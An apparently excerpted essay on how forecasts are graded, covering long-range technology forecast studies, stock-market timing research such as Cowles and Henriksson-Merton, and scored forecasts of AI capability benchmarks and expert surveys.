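Mullins's test can't establish the study's conclusion that every method beat a random guess. Mullins tested whether each method was significantly worse than the guess, and counted it as better if it wasn't. Expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, below the 21% expected from a random guess on the study's assumptions, and passed only because the sample was too small to show that it was worse.

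Mullins also concludes that long-range forecasts are about equally likely to be too early and too late. But that conclusion rests on the 236 events that happened and so had a date error. Most of the other 187 still hadn't happened although their predicted dates had passed, so those forecasts were too early. If all 187 were too early and the 236 were split evenly, about 72% of the forecasts were too early. Scoring only the AI milestones that models have already reached is the same mistake, except that here the scorers left out the forecasts that were too early.

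The expert forecasts show how misleading it can be to average date errors over only the events that happened. Two thirds of the experts' predictions hadn't come true at all, but the events that did happen came six years earlier than expected on average, which makes the experts look too cautious. Some of those early events had already happened when the experts predicted them. For example, the 1964 report expected the military to have a light, personal rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942.

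The 30% rule also affects the comparison of horizons, because it allows an error of three years on either side for a 10-year forecast and nine for a 30-year one. Mullins found no horizon more accurate than another, with success rates of 34% for forecasts of 10 years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for more than 20. Under this rule, equal success rates mean that the errors in years grew roughly in proportion to the horizon. This is expected if forecasters mostly misjudge the pace of change, because overestimating the pace by 20% makes every date early by the same fraction of the wait.

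### How much

Forecasts of size can look much worse when graded as forecasts of date. Mullins's team treated all of its forecasts as predictions of when something would first happen, including those that gave a size for a fixed year. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that commissioned the study, gives an example in a footnote to its review. In 1978 forecasters predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, 3.3 percentage points higher. But the rate had reached 55% in 1985, five years early on a 12-year forecast, so Mullins's team marked the forecast as a failure.

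In a stranger case, a 1975 forecast correctly predicted which antennas NASA's deep-space stations would have in 1985, but the stations had had them since 1972. The team recorded a date error of 13 years and marked the forecast as wrong. By contrast, it gave a date error of zero to statements that didn't predict when something would happen, for example, that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000.

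Researchers who study technology costs have tested forecasts of size more directly by hindcasting. They fit a trend to the data up to some past year, forecast the later years, and compare the forecast with what happened. In 2013 Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues used this method to compare six forecasting rules on the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, did best. A general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls at a constant percentage rate over time, was close behind.

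*Forecasting Technological Innovation*, a 2012 hindcasting paper, found that production predicts cost better than time does, and the result held in randomly chosen parts of its database. But a forecast based on production gives a size without a date. "Solar panels will cost half as much once the world has made four times as many" becomes a dated forecast only when someone also predicts how fast factories will make them, which adds another source of error.

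In 2016 Farmer and François Lafond worked out how fast such errors should grow. Suppose the logarithm of a technology's performance (or of its cost, with the sign reversed) rises by g a year on average, plus an independent random surprise each year with standard deviation σ. After τ years the surprises have a total variance of τσ². The forecaster also has to estimate g from m years of past data, which gives an error with variance σ²/m. That error repeats every year, so after τ years it contributes τ²σ²/m. The total is

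variance of the size error = σ² (τ + τ²/m).

At short horizons the first term dominates, and errors grow with the square root of the horizon. When the horizon is longer than the period of past data, the second term dominates, and errors grow in proportion to the horizon. Farmer and Lafond tested a version of this model on 53 technologies, allowing surprises to be correlated from year to year, and it described the spread of the hindcasting errors well.

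People forecasting without such a model also make errors about size that depend heavily on the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports early results from its 2022 tournament, in which forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology and underestimated it in AI.

### Turning a size error into a date error

On a steady exponential trend, a size error converts into a date error by division. If a forecast for a given date is too high by some factor, then

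date error ≈ ln(predicted size / actual size) / g,

where g is the yearly growth in the natural logarithm of the actual size. The result is the extra time that the real trend needs to reach the predicted level. If the forecast is too low, the result is negative, because the trend passed that level earlier.

| Growth | Time lost by a forecast that was twice too high |
|---|---|
| 10% a year | 7.3 years |
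| Doubling every 2 years | 2 years |
| Doubling every 7 months | 7 months |
| Doubling every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate for time horizons | 3.6 months |

When a quantity grows in a straight line, the error in years is the error in size divided by the growth per year. The Canadian employment rate rose by about 0.7 percentage points a year between 1985 and 1990, so an error of 3.3 points equals about 4.7 years, close to the five-year error that Mullins's team recorded. The same mistake looks small in percentage points and large in years because the rate was changing slowly.

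Whether dates are harder to forecast than sizes depends on how fast the trend moves compared with how far results stray from it. Two invented cases with similar errors in size illustrate this.

| | Slow technology | Fast technology |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 10% a year | Three doublings a year |
| Typical surprise in a year | 10% | Half a doubling |
| Past data | 20 years | 3 years |
| Horizon | 10 years | 1 year |
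| Typical size error | A factor of 1.5 | A factor of 1.5 |
| Typical date error | 4.1 years | 2.3 months |
| Date error as a share of the horizon | 41% | 19% |

The date is quite predictable for the fast technology, even though its yearly surprises are more than three times as large as the slow one's. If the slow technology grew by only 1% a year, the formula would give a date error of 39 years. The formula would no longer be a useful approximation then, because a run of bad years could keep the technology from ever reaching the threshold. When a quantity barely changes, a forecaster can estimate its future size sensibly but can say almost nothing useful about when it will reach a threshold.

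This probably helps explain why computers do so well in the old evaluations. Albright's 80% is one example. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, but said they couldn't explain this from their data. For decades, computing hardware doubled its performance about every two years. Mullins's 30% rule allows a 20-year forecast to miss by six years. A forecaster who overestimated a computer's performance by a factor of two would miss the date by about two years and pass. The same overestimate for something growing at 10% a year would mean a miss of 7.3 years, which fails. Graders who score dates therefore forgive larger size errors in fast-moving fields.

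The same division converts A's and B's size errors into the errors in their median dates. When the record reached 8 hours, A's median path was 0.77 doublings too high and B's was 0.62 too low. The scorer divides each size error by the speed that forecaster expected, because the date error depends on when the forecast path reaches 8 hours. This gives date errors of 3.1 months for A and 4.9 months for B, so B has the smaller size error but the larger date error.

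### Vague wording and lenient graders

The grades in all these studies depend on how graders interpreted the forecasts. One 1964 RAND forecast was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that the internet would satisfy this in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Mullins's team wrote a dictionary of vague terms so that its researchers would interpret them consistently, but 41% of the checked forecasts still needed at least moderate interpretation.

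New Space Economy recommends splitting a technology forecast into separate claims about feasibility, a working prototype, operational use, commercial adoption and large economic effects. A forecast of laser communications, for instance, could be right about the demonstration and wrong about mass adoption. If the forecaster hasn't said which claim counts, the grader has to choose, usually after learning what happened.

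A grader who knows the outcome can easily find a reading of the forecast that fits it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil is an extreme case. According to Hines, another futurist, Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his predictions were exactly right and only 3% were wrong. Luu, an outside grader, put his accuracy at 7% and criticized "optimistic 'rounding up' of facts". The two may have graded different predictions, so hindsight may not account for the whole gap. Hines and his colleagues had graded their own forecasts at about 67%, and Hines found the much harsher results from Albright's panel sobering.

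In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to judge it with hindsight. They found it too optimistic, and many had lost faith in the whole project.

Selection can distort the record before anyone grades it. People remember old forecasts that were strikingly right or wrong, and writers on both sides pick the examples that suit them. Kahn and Wiener's list survived because their book was famous; a biographer of Kahn, quoted by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), called it "the fundamental text" of futurology. Fame doesn't obviously favor accurate or inaccurate forecasts, but their list can't represent the forecasts of lesser-known people. Japan's surveys avoid this problem because the government kept every topic.

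Mullins's team also left out about 43% of the forecasts that were clear enough to grade, because it ran out of time or couldn't find good evidence. The success rate would drop from 35% to 20% if all of those had failed, and rise to 63% if all had succeeded. Neither is likely, but checkers will tend to overstate the success rate if they can find the date of an event more easily than proof that it never happened.

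### How much the record can teach

In the 2019 Open Philanthropy review, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that it is difficult to learn much from past long-range forecasts. He objects that their wording was vague and that forecasters rarely stated probabilities. Getting half your predictions right is good if you were 50% confident in them and bad if you were 90% confident. Graders also usually lacked a simple baseline, such as extending the old trend, so they couldn't tell hard forecasts from easy ones. Few forecasters expected anyone to check their forecasts, so they had little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser applies the same criticism to Mullins's study, which he commissioned, and advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

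Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that the track record of futurists seems fine. He relied on a grading of old predictions made by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Because they were famous for their fiction, it is less of a worry that they were selected for accurate predictions. But they gave no probabilities either, so Muehlhauser's main objection still applies.

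Muehlhauser's own review contains better evidence, from the political scientist Philip Tetlock's long-running study of expert predictions. Forecasters gave probabilities for fixed sets of possible answers, so Tetlock knew how well a random guesser would do. Experts' probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points on average for short-term questions, mostly one or two years ahead, and by about 16 for longer ones, mostly three to five years ahead. Their ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones fell by about a fifth from short-term to longer questions. Accuracy therefore declined with the horizon, but less than people often claim. The questions were about elections, budgets and wars, and the study doesn't show how well experts would forecast technology over 20 years.

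Hindcasting also avoids most of Muehlhauser's objections, since the forecasts are exact numbers, a computer can make thousands of them, and a forecast of no change provides a baseline. But researchers can hindcast only technologies with decades of recorded prices, which excludes those that failed early. This selection probably makes the measured errors too small for a new technology whose future is in doubt.

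The studies also differ in which of the three kinds of question their data could have answered, had the forecasters given probabilities.

| Study | What the graders checked | Kind of question the data could support |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | Whether each innovation arrived by 2000 | Yes-or-no |
| Kott and Perconti | How accurately each statement described 2020 | Yes-or-no, if split into precise claims |
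| Yokoo | Whether each topic had been realized, fully or partly | Date, using the five-yearly assessments |
| Finley and Parente | Whether and when each development happened | Date, with a probability of "never" |
| Fye and colleagues | Whether and when each event happened | Date |
| Mullins | Whether each event came close to its date | Date for some forecasts, size for others |
| Hindcasts of technology costs | The cost in each later year | All three |

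Only the hindcasts could support all three, because a trend with a stated spread gives a full forecast surface. They are also the only studies here that could have compared date errors with size errors for the same forecasts. For a steady trend, the growth rate converts one kind of error into the other.

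## What the record of market-timing forecasts adds

Stock market forecasts are a stricter test of dates than technology forecasts are. A market timer tries to hold stocks while they rise and cash while they fall. Someone who rightly expects a fall but sells a year too early misses a year of gains, and may do worse than someone with no opinion. Economists have graded published market forecasts since the early 1930s, and the better studies graded all of them, including those for months when little happened.

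### Forecasters of the 1930s and 1940s

Alfred Cowles's *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (1933) followed 24 financial publications from January 1928 to June 1932. As a group, they did 4% a year worse than the average of purely random forecasts, according to Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle*, which quotes the results. The best records were hardly better than luck, and there was some evidence that the worst were too bad to be luck.

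The follow-up paper, *Stock Market Forecasting* (Cowles, 1944), explains the scoring. Two readers separately rated how bullish each forecast was, and Cowles converted the average rating into q, the fraction of an investor's money to hold in stocks. A fully bullish forecast meant all of it, a doubtful one half, and a fully bearish one none. If the market returned r that week, the investor's money changed by a factor of 1 + q × r. The benchmark investor always kept half in stocks, which gave a factor of 1 + r/2. In a week when the market fell 10%, a fully bullish forecast scored 0.90, a doubtful one 0.95 and a fully bearish one 1.00.

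This time Cowles followed 11 of the publications, seven of them for 15.5 years. On average they beat the benchmark by only 0.2% a year. The best beat it by 6.02% a year and the worst trailed it by 5.62%, roughly the spread that luck would produce. More than half of the original publications had shut down by then, so even that average gain probably overstates the profession's performance.

The forecasters were also far too optimistic. Of 6,904 forecasts, 4,712 were bullish and 1,085 bearish, although the market was falling for 98 of the 186 months and prices ended about a third lower than they began. Cowles suggested that readers prefer good news and that a pessimistic forecaster would struggle to stay in business.

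One publication did better. Cowles traced its forecasts back to 1903 and found that following them for 40 years would have earned 14.2% a year, against 10.9% for holding the stocks in the Dow Jones index throughout. Cowles had picked it as the best of 11, but the years before 1928 played no part in that choice, so they are a fairer test. Its forecasters, who had the most successful timing record in the study, waited until the market seemed to have turned and then followed it, rather than trying to predict when it would turn.

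Cowles thought the method worked because stock prices have some inertia. In a century of monthly data, prices moved in the same direction as the month before 62.5% of the time. Part of this pattern came from averaging prices within each month. In 1960 the statistician Holbrook Working showed that such averaging makes a random series appear to have momentum, raising the figure from 50% to about 58%, and Cowles corrected his work.

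Cowles's treatment of William Peter Hamilton, a *Wall Street Journal* editor, has also drawn criticism. Hamilton made 90 calls over 26 years, and 45 were right. Following them would have earned 12% a year, against 15.5% for the Dow Jones stocks. But Hamilton's followers would have held cash for some of that time, which put less of their money at risk. *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*, by Dimanid and Veloce, notes that Cowles compared the returns without adjusting for this.

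### Newsletters and funds

A much larger study fixed that problem. Graham and Harvey (1994), in *Market Timing Ability and Volatility Implied in Investment Newsletters' Asset Allocation Recommendations*, examined 15,133 monthly recommendations from 237 newsletters that told subscribers how to divide their money between stocks and cash. The data covered June 1980 to December 1992. Newsletters that closed stayed in the sample, which matters because only 13 lasted the whole period.

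For each of 237 newsletters, Graham and Harvey built a fixed mix of stocks and cash that would have been as volatile as the newsletter's portfolio. Of these newsletters, 200 earned less than their fixed mix.

Before months when the market rose, 58.1% of the newsletters tended to raise the portion of money in stocks, but 53.1% also tended to raise it before months when the market fell. Citing only the first figure could make the newsletters look skilled, when most of that apparent skill was a habit of buying. Neither tendency was statistically significant for the newsletters as a group.

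After adjusting for risk, a newsletter that had beaten the market one year had a 37.3% chance of doing so the next, while one that had lagged had a 67.6% chance of lagging again. The published version, Graham and Harvey (1996), reports that the newsletters held no information about future returns, but that prices swung more after the newsletters disagreed more. As a group, the newsletters gave some information about the size of coming price moves but none about their direction.

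Later studies found only slightly different results. Graham and Harvey (1997), in *Grading the Performance of Market-Timing Newsletters*, looked at 326 newsletter strategies from 1983 to 1995 and again found no special knowledge in the group, though newsletters on a streak of correct calls may have been worth reading. Cuthbertson, Nitzsche and O'Sullivan (2006), in *The Market Timing Ability of UK Equity Mutual Funds*, found significant timing skill in about 1.5% of funds, while 10% to 20% timed the market significantly badly. At the 5% significance level they used, luck alone should make at least 2.5% of funds look skilled, though they may be right that the few skilled funds had private information.

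### The Henriksson-Merton test

Counting correct calls is a poor way to measure timing skill, because markets rise more often than they fall and anyone who always predicts a rise will usually be right. In 1981 Robert Merton worked out when a forecast of market direction is valuable to an investor, and Henriksson and Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance*, developed a statistical test based on his result.

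Let p₁ be the share of falls that the forecaster called in advance, and p₂ the share of rises. (A "rise" is a month in which stocks earn more than a safe investment such as government bills.) The forecasts have value if

p₁ + p₂ > 1.

Suppose that over ten years the market rises in 80 months and falls in 40.

| Forecaster | Falls called | Rises called | Months right | p₁ + p₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
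| Always predicts a fall | 40 of 40 | 0 of 80 | 33% | 1.0 |
| Always predicts a rise | 0 of 40 | 80 of 80 | 67% | 1.0 |
| Predicts a fall at random, three months in ten | 12 of 40 | 56 of 80 | 57% | 1.0 |
| Has some skill | 20 of 40 | 56 of 80 | 63% | 1.2 |

A forecaster who always predicts a crash will predict every crash that happens, and one who always predicts a rise is right more often than the skilled forecaster, but both score exactly 1.

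Bayes' rule explains why p₁ + p₂ = 1 is the dividing line. When a forecaster predicts a fall, the listener should multiply the odds of a fall by p₁/(1 − p₂), which is how much more often the forecaster says "fall" before falls than before rises. On the dividing line this ratio is 1, so the forecast doesn't change the odds. For the skilled forecaster the ratio is 0.5/0.3, which raises the chance of a fall from 33% to 45%, though a rise is still more likely.

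A sum below 1 can also be useful. A forecaster who is always wrong scores 0, and an investor who knows this can do the opposite every time.

The test calculates the chance of getting at least a given number of matches if the predictions had nothing to do with the market. It holds fixed the number of falls and the number of times the forecaster predicted one. The skilled forecaster predicted 44 falls, of which about 15 would match by luck. The chance of matching 20 or more by luck is about 3%.

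The average forecaster Cowles studied fails this test. Cowles divided the 15.5 years into 17 major swings and found that the average forecaster was right in every rising market and wrong in every falling one, so p₂ = 1, p₁ = 0, and their sum is exactly 1.

The test is easy to apply because it ignores the size of a move, but this means a 1% fall counts as much as a 40% fall. Henriksson and Merton assume that a forecaster's chance of being right doesn't depend on how large the move is. A forecaster who misses the small falls but predicts the crashes could score close to 1 and still be very valuable. Cowles's method avoids this problem by weighting each call by how far the market moved.

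### Whether a boom will crash, and when

Eugene Fama, a Nobel-winning economist, doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested this on American industries in *Bubbles for Fama* (2018). They found 40 cases between 1928 and 2012 in which an industry's stocks had at least doubled over two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points.

"Bubbles for Fama" defines a crash as a fall of at least 40% from some point in the two years after a boom. By that definition, 21 of the 40 booms crashed and 19 didn't. The paper set a deadline because without one, a person could call a bubble in 1996 and claim to be right when it burst in 2000.

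Fama was correct about the average. In the two years after a boom, the industries returned 0%, the same as the market. But that average combined a 42% loss in the industries that crashed with a 46% gain in the others. A forecast of the average return would have hidden this split from investors, while a forecast of the whole distribution could have shown both possibilities.

The size of the boom also helped to predict a crash.

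| How far the industry beat the market over two years | Chance of a crash in the next two years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 53% |
| 150% | 80% |

The 40 booms are weaker evidence than 40 independent cases would be, because four of them were part of the technology bubble of the late 1990s. Greenwood and colleagues found similar results in other countries, where 53 of 107 booms crashed, though those cases overlap too.

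Dating the peak was much harder. In the 21 American cases, prices peaked an average of six months after the boom first met the definition, with a range of zero to 17 months. Nine peaked within three months, and six took 11 months or more. The standard deviation was about five months, nearly as long as the average wait. The waits would look much the same if the peak had the same chance of arriving each month, so an investor who had already waited six months would have learned little about how much longer to wait.

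Being early was expensive because prices rose another 30% on average between the first signal and the peak. If prices rose by that average, an investor who sold borrowed stocks at the first signal, planning to buy them back at a lower price, would be down 30% at the peak. Prices would then have to fall 23% for the investor to break even.

Someone could correctly predict a crash and its size and still lose money by acting on the prediction. Precious metals stocks, for example, met the definition of a boom in December 1979, rose another 108% over nine months, and then fell 48%. After the crash they were still about 8% above their price when they first met the definition.

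### A warning that came early

In 1996 the economist Robert Shiller warned that American stocks were overvalued. The S&P 500 stood at 29 times its companies' average earnings over the previous decade, and his research with John Campbell had found that high ratios tended to precede low returns. Project Syndicate's *Semi Rational Exuberance* recounts his prediction that the index would lose value after inflation over the ten years to January 2006, and that investors would earn nothing even with dividends.

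Investors earned about 6% a year after inflation and nearly doubled their money. Greenwood and colleagues note that prices doubled after the warning before they fell.

In March 2009 the index closed at 677, below its December 1996 level of roughly 740 and about a third lower after inflation. Shiller was eventually right about the size, but it took 12 years, and the index was back above 1,100 within a year. Someone who sold in 1996 and bought back at the bottom would have come out ahead of someone who held on, but nobody knew in advance when the bottom would come.

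*Semi Rational Exuberance* attributes the error in Shiller's forecast to faster productivity growth, a shift of income from workers to company profits, and investors' greater tolerance for risk. None of the three was obvious in 1996. The column calls betting on the forecast reasonable but extremely risky, which suggests that its range was as much at fault as its central value. A range that reflected the uncertainty would have given a decade of good returns a fair chance.

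### Judging people by the crashes that came

Shiller became famous for predicting crashes, but Fama, who shared the Nobel Prize with him, is unimpressed. In WABE's *What's A Bubble?*, Fama complains that after each crash the media look for somebody who predicted it, and with enough forecasters there will always be one.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show how badly this can distort the grading. In their simulation, each outcome has a predictable part and a larger random part. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and the correct distribution of the rest. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution and gives the same forecast every time. The "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast, when the outcome's standard deviation is 1. The scores below are averages over 10,000 outcomes,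 and lower is better.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | CRPS weighted to high thresholds, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on extreme outcomes. The ranking reverses in the same way under the log score. Most extreme outcomes are partly luck, so an honest forecast made beforehand will usually be too low.

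Lerch and colleagues also show how forecasters can best exploit such a grader. If the grader multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, a forecaster who believes in the density g gets the best expected score by reporting a density proportional to w(y) × g(y). When only crashes count, the forecaster does best to report a crash as certain, just as A did best to call an early milestone certain when only early ones counted.

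The repair is to attach the weight to the threshold:

∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

This is the threshold-weighted CRPS, which can emphasize any part of the range, not only dates before the scoring date. A grader who cares about extreme outcomes can set w(x) to 1 above some high threshold and 0 below it. A quiet year still affects the score, because the rule penalizes the extremist for all the probability placed above the threshold. The extremist ranks last again in the last column of the table.

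But the weighted score barely separates the perfect forecaster from the unconditional one. When Lerch and colleagues compared statistical tests for telling good forecasts from bad ones, tests based on the ordinary log score generally did at least as well as those based on weighted scores. A grader with a limited number of outcomes should therefore start with an ordinary proper score on all of them, and add a weighted one if a decision depends on the extremes.

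Selective grading can badly hurt honest forecasters. In 2012, an Italian court sentenced six scientists to prison for failing to warn people of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309. They were later acquitted.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends grouping forecasts by what the forecaster predicted, never by what happened. To check someone's crash forecasts, an evaluator would take every year for which they gave a 10% chance and see whether a crash came in about one in ten. Tichy gives the example of a supermarket, where the forecast for an item that sold nothing that day can't have been too low, because sales can't be negative. A manager who looked only at those items would conclude that the forecasts were too high, however good they were.

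### What carries over to AI milestones

Graders of AI forecasts should score every period, including those in which nothing arrived. Suppose one person says each January that there is a 90% chance of a certain milestone that year, another says 20%, and it arrives in the fifth year. In that year alone, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.64, and the first person looks like the better forecaster. Over all five years, the second person does better, with an average score of 0.16 against 0.65.

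Graders should also compare forecasters with a constant forecast, as Cowles did with an investor who always kept half in stocks. For a capability record, the obvious one is that the recent pace will continue. In the running example, METR's trend since 2019 would have put the record at 7.3 hours after 12 months, and its trend since 2023 would have put it at 13.8 hours. The actual record was 9 hours. Measured in doublings, the CRPS is 0.31 for the 2019 trend and 0.62 for the 2023 trend, compared with 0.49 for A and 0.43 for B. A and B therefore score worse than the older trend but better than the newer one. Because the result depends on which trend is the baseline, the grader has to choose it before the year begins.

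The Henriksson-Merton test works here too, if forecasters say each quarter whether progress will be faster or slower than the trend. Someone who always says "faster" scores 1. But the test needs more data than is yet available for AI forecasts. After ten quarters, five of them fast, a forecaster who had correctly called four of the fast ones and four of the slow ones would score 1.6, but a forecaster with no skill would score at least that high about one time in ten.

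Finally, an early forecast should count as an error with a cost. A company that tightens its security too soon pays for protection it doesn't need yet, and one that tightens it too late is exposed. If a month of exposure costs four times as much as a month of unneeded protection, the company should be ready by the 20th-percentile date of the forecast it trusts, because 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. That is 6.2 months for a company that trusts A and 12.5 for one that trusts B. The record reached 8 hours at 11.1 months, so A's company paid for 4.8 months of unneeded protection. B's company was exposed for 1.4 months, which cost more, the equivalent of 5.7 months of protection.

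### Where markets differ

Stock prices react to forecasts. If investors believed a prediction that the market would crash in June, they would sell in May, and the crash would come early. A reliable public method of timing the market would stop working once enough people used it, which is one reason timing skill is so rare. A forecast that AI will reach an eight-hour time horizon next June may attract investment or prompt regulation, but it doesn't bring the milestone forward to today.

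Stock prices also follow no steady trend that a forecaster can extend. The discussion paper *Why so Glum?* found that a random walk, in which future changes are unpredictable, did as well as any estimated model over one to 12 months, even when the models used actual future dividends and earnings. AI capability records often follow a trend, which makes milestone dates easier to forecast. This predictability also weakens the forecaster's dilemma, because in the simulations of Lerch and colleagues the extremist won only when outcomes were hard to predict.

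This difference depends on the measure, because some AI milestones are themselves prices. *AI 2027* predicted when the leading company would reach a valuation of $500 billion, and that forecast has the same difficulties as any other market forecast.

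## How AI capability forecasts have scored

Scored AI forecasts include dates from a 2016 survey of experts, sizes from several benchmark contests, and probabilities from a 2022 tournament. Forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. However, the 2016 experts got the overall pace about right, and in 2025 a large group of forecasters came close on most benchmarks but missed badly on revenue.

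### The 2016 survey of experts

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how many years it would take for each of 32 narrow tasks to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The tasks included writing a top-forty song and beating humans at the video game Angry Birds. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, graded the median answers six and a half years later. A task counted as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year of trying, so Levermore compared the forecasts for the first five and a half years with what public AI systems had done by February 2023.

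Levermore judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% range of 7 to 15, and that the experts had expected about 9. The experts' Brier score was 0.19. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and giving every task a 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22. So the experts gained about 0.03 from getting the overall pace right and about another 0.03 from knowing which tasks would come first. When Levermore shuffled the experts' dates at random among the tasks, the score was 0.31.

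Levermore also tested how the Brier score would have changed if the experts had been more or less optimistic. Making every date 1.5 times later or 1.5 times sooner worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27. A shift of 1.2 times gave 0.25 for later dates and 0.21 for sooner ones.

Part of that last gap probably comes from the method. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last probability the experts had given, instead of fitting a curve to their three answers. Most tasks had one of their three dates at five years. Making that date 1.2 times later moves it to six years, just past the cut-off, so a 50% forecast drops to 10%. If AI did the task, the penalty rises from 0.25 to 0.81. A smooth curve would have changed much less, so the test exaggerates how precisely the experts had judged the pace.

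*Through a Glass Darkly*, an Asterisk essay on the survey, initially calls the accuracy of the 352 experts "mind-boggling" but qualifies that judgment when it turns to the 2022 follow-up survey. Only one of the experts' 90% forecasts had come due, the one about Angry Birds, and it was wrong.

The score covers only the half of the experts who were asked for years. The other half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and none of those dates had arrived by 2023. As in the later surveys, asking for years sometimes produced earlier forecasts. The experts asked for years put a 50% chance of a top-forty song 10 years away, while those asked for probabilities gave it a 27.5% chance within 10 years. The ten-year mark passed in the summer of 2026, so a scorer could now grade both halves on the same tasks.

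### Metaculus questions up to 2023

In 2023 Metaculus scored all of its resolved AI questions, partly to answer a claim that its forecasts were "near chance". That claim was based on a Brier score of 0.237 from a smaller sample. The full set had 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions about a quantity or a date. Metaculus scored both the median of its users' forecasts and the "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the result toward the extremes.

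| | Users' median | Metaculus Prediction | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| 88 quantities and dates (CRPS) | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

Metaculus users beat the baseline by 44% on questions about quantities and by 17% on yes-or-no questions, and Metaculus concluded that they had done better on quantities. But the two percentages don't measure the same thing. The baseline for a quantity spreads the probability evenly over the range that the question's writer chose, and a very wide range makes that baseline easy to beat.

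Pushing forecasts toward the extremes helped on yes-or-no questions and hurt on quantities. In a discussion of the results, Metaculus' Peter Mühlbacher said that the users had already been overconfident on the quantities they forecast worst, and that pushing the forecasts further increased their overconfidence. The log score penalized the adjustment more than the CRPS did.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked for bias in forecasts on 69 resolved questions from a tournament with prize money. For each question, forecasters predicted a quantity over a period of six months to several years. The forecasts were unbiased overall, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of papers that researchers would publish.

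Forecasts in the tournament averaged only 0.70 on Metaculus' log score, where higher is better and an even spread over the range gets 0. The average for all of the site's questions about quantities was 2.17. About 70% of the forecasts beat the even spread. Prieto found no sign that forecasts over longer periods were less accurate. Most forecasts that were too optimistic were far off, with the outcome below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th.

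### Benchmark contests from 2021 to 2023

A forecasting contest on four benchmarks produced the best-known early surprise. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on each benchmark on 30 June of each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition math problems, on which the best score was then 6.9%.

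The forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% on the MATH benchmark for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results were in the far upper tail of the forecasters' distributions. Their forecasts were closer for video recognition and slightly too optimistic for resistance to deliberately misleading images.

The 50.3% result on MATH came from Minerva, a Google model, and was published on 30 June, the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low.

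A date question would have shown almost the same error even if the release had come a day later. The forecasters expected 31% in June 2024 and 52% in June 2025, which implies 50.3% in about May 2025, almost three years after that score was reached.

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) then compared several groups. The best score on MATH by June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of a forecast Steinhardt had registered the year before. The MMLU outcome was at the 66th percentile of his forecast. The Metaculus crowd did about as well as Steinhardt or slightly better. Hypermind did well on MATH, but the MMLU outcome again fell far outside its distribution. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself highest, followed by AI experts from a separate 2022 tournament, superforecasters from that tournament, and Hypermind.

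The evidence for the middle of that ranking was weak. The tournament's forecasts were for 2024, which was still in the future, so Steinhardt graded them against Metaculus forecasts from August 2023. Those gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would be above the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would be above the experts'. In April 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field, cited the experiment to support the view that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters still lagged. Steinhardt had warned that the part about his own forecasts rested on only two benchmarks.

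### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. On AI, the institute reported the probabilities that each group had given to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
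| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

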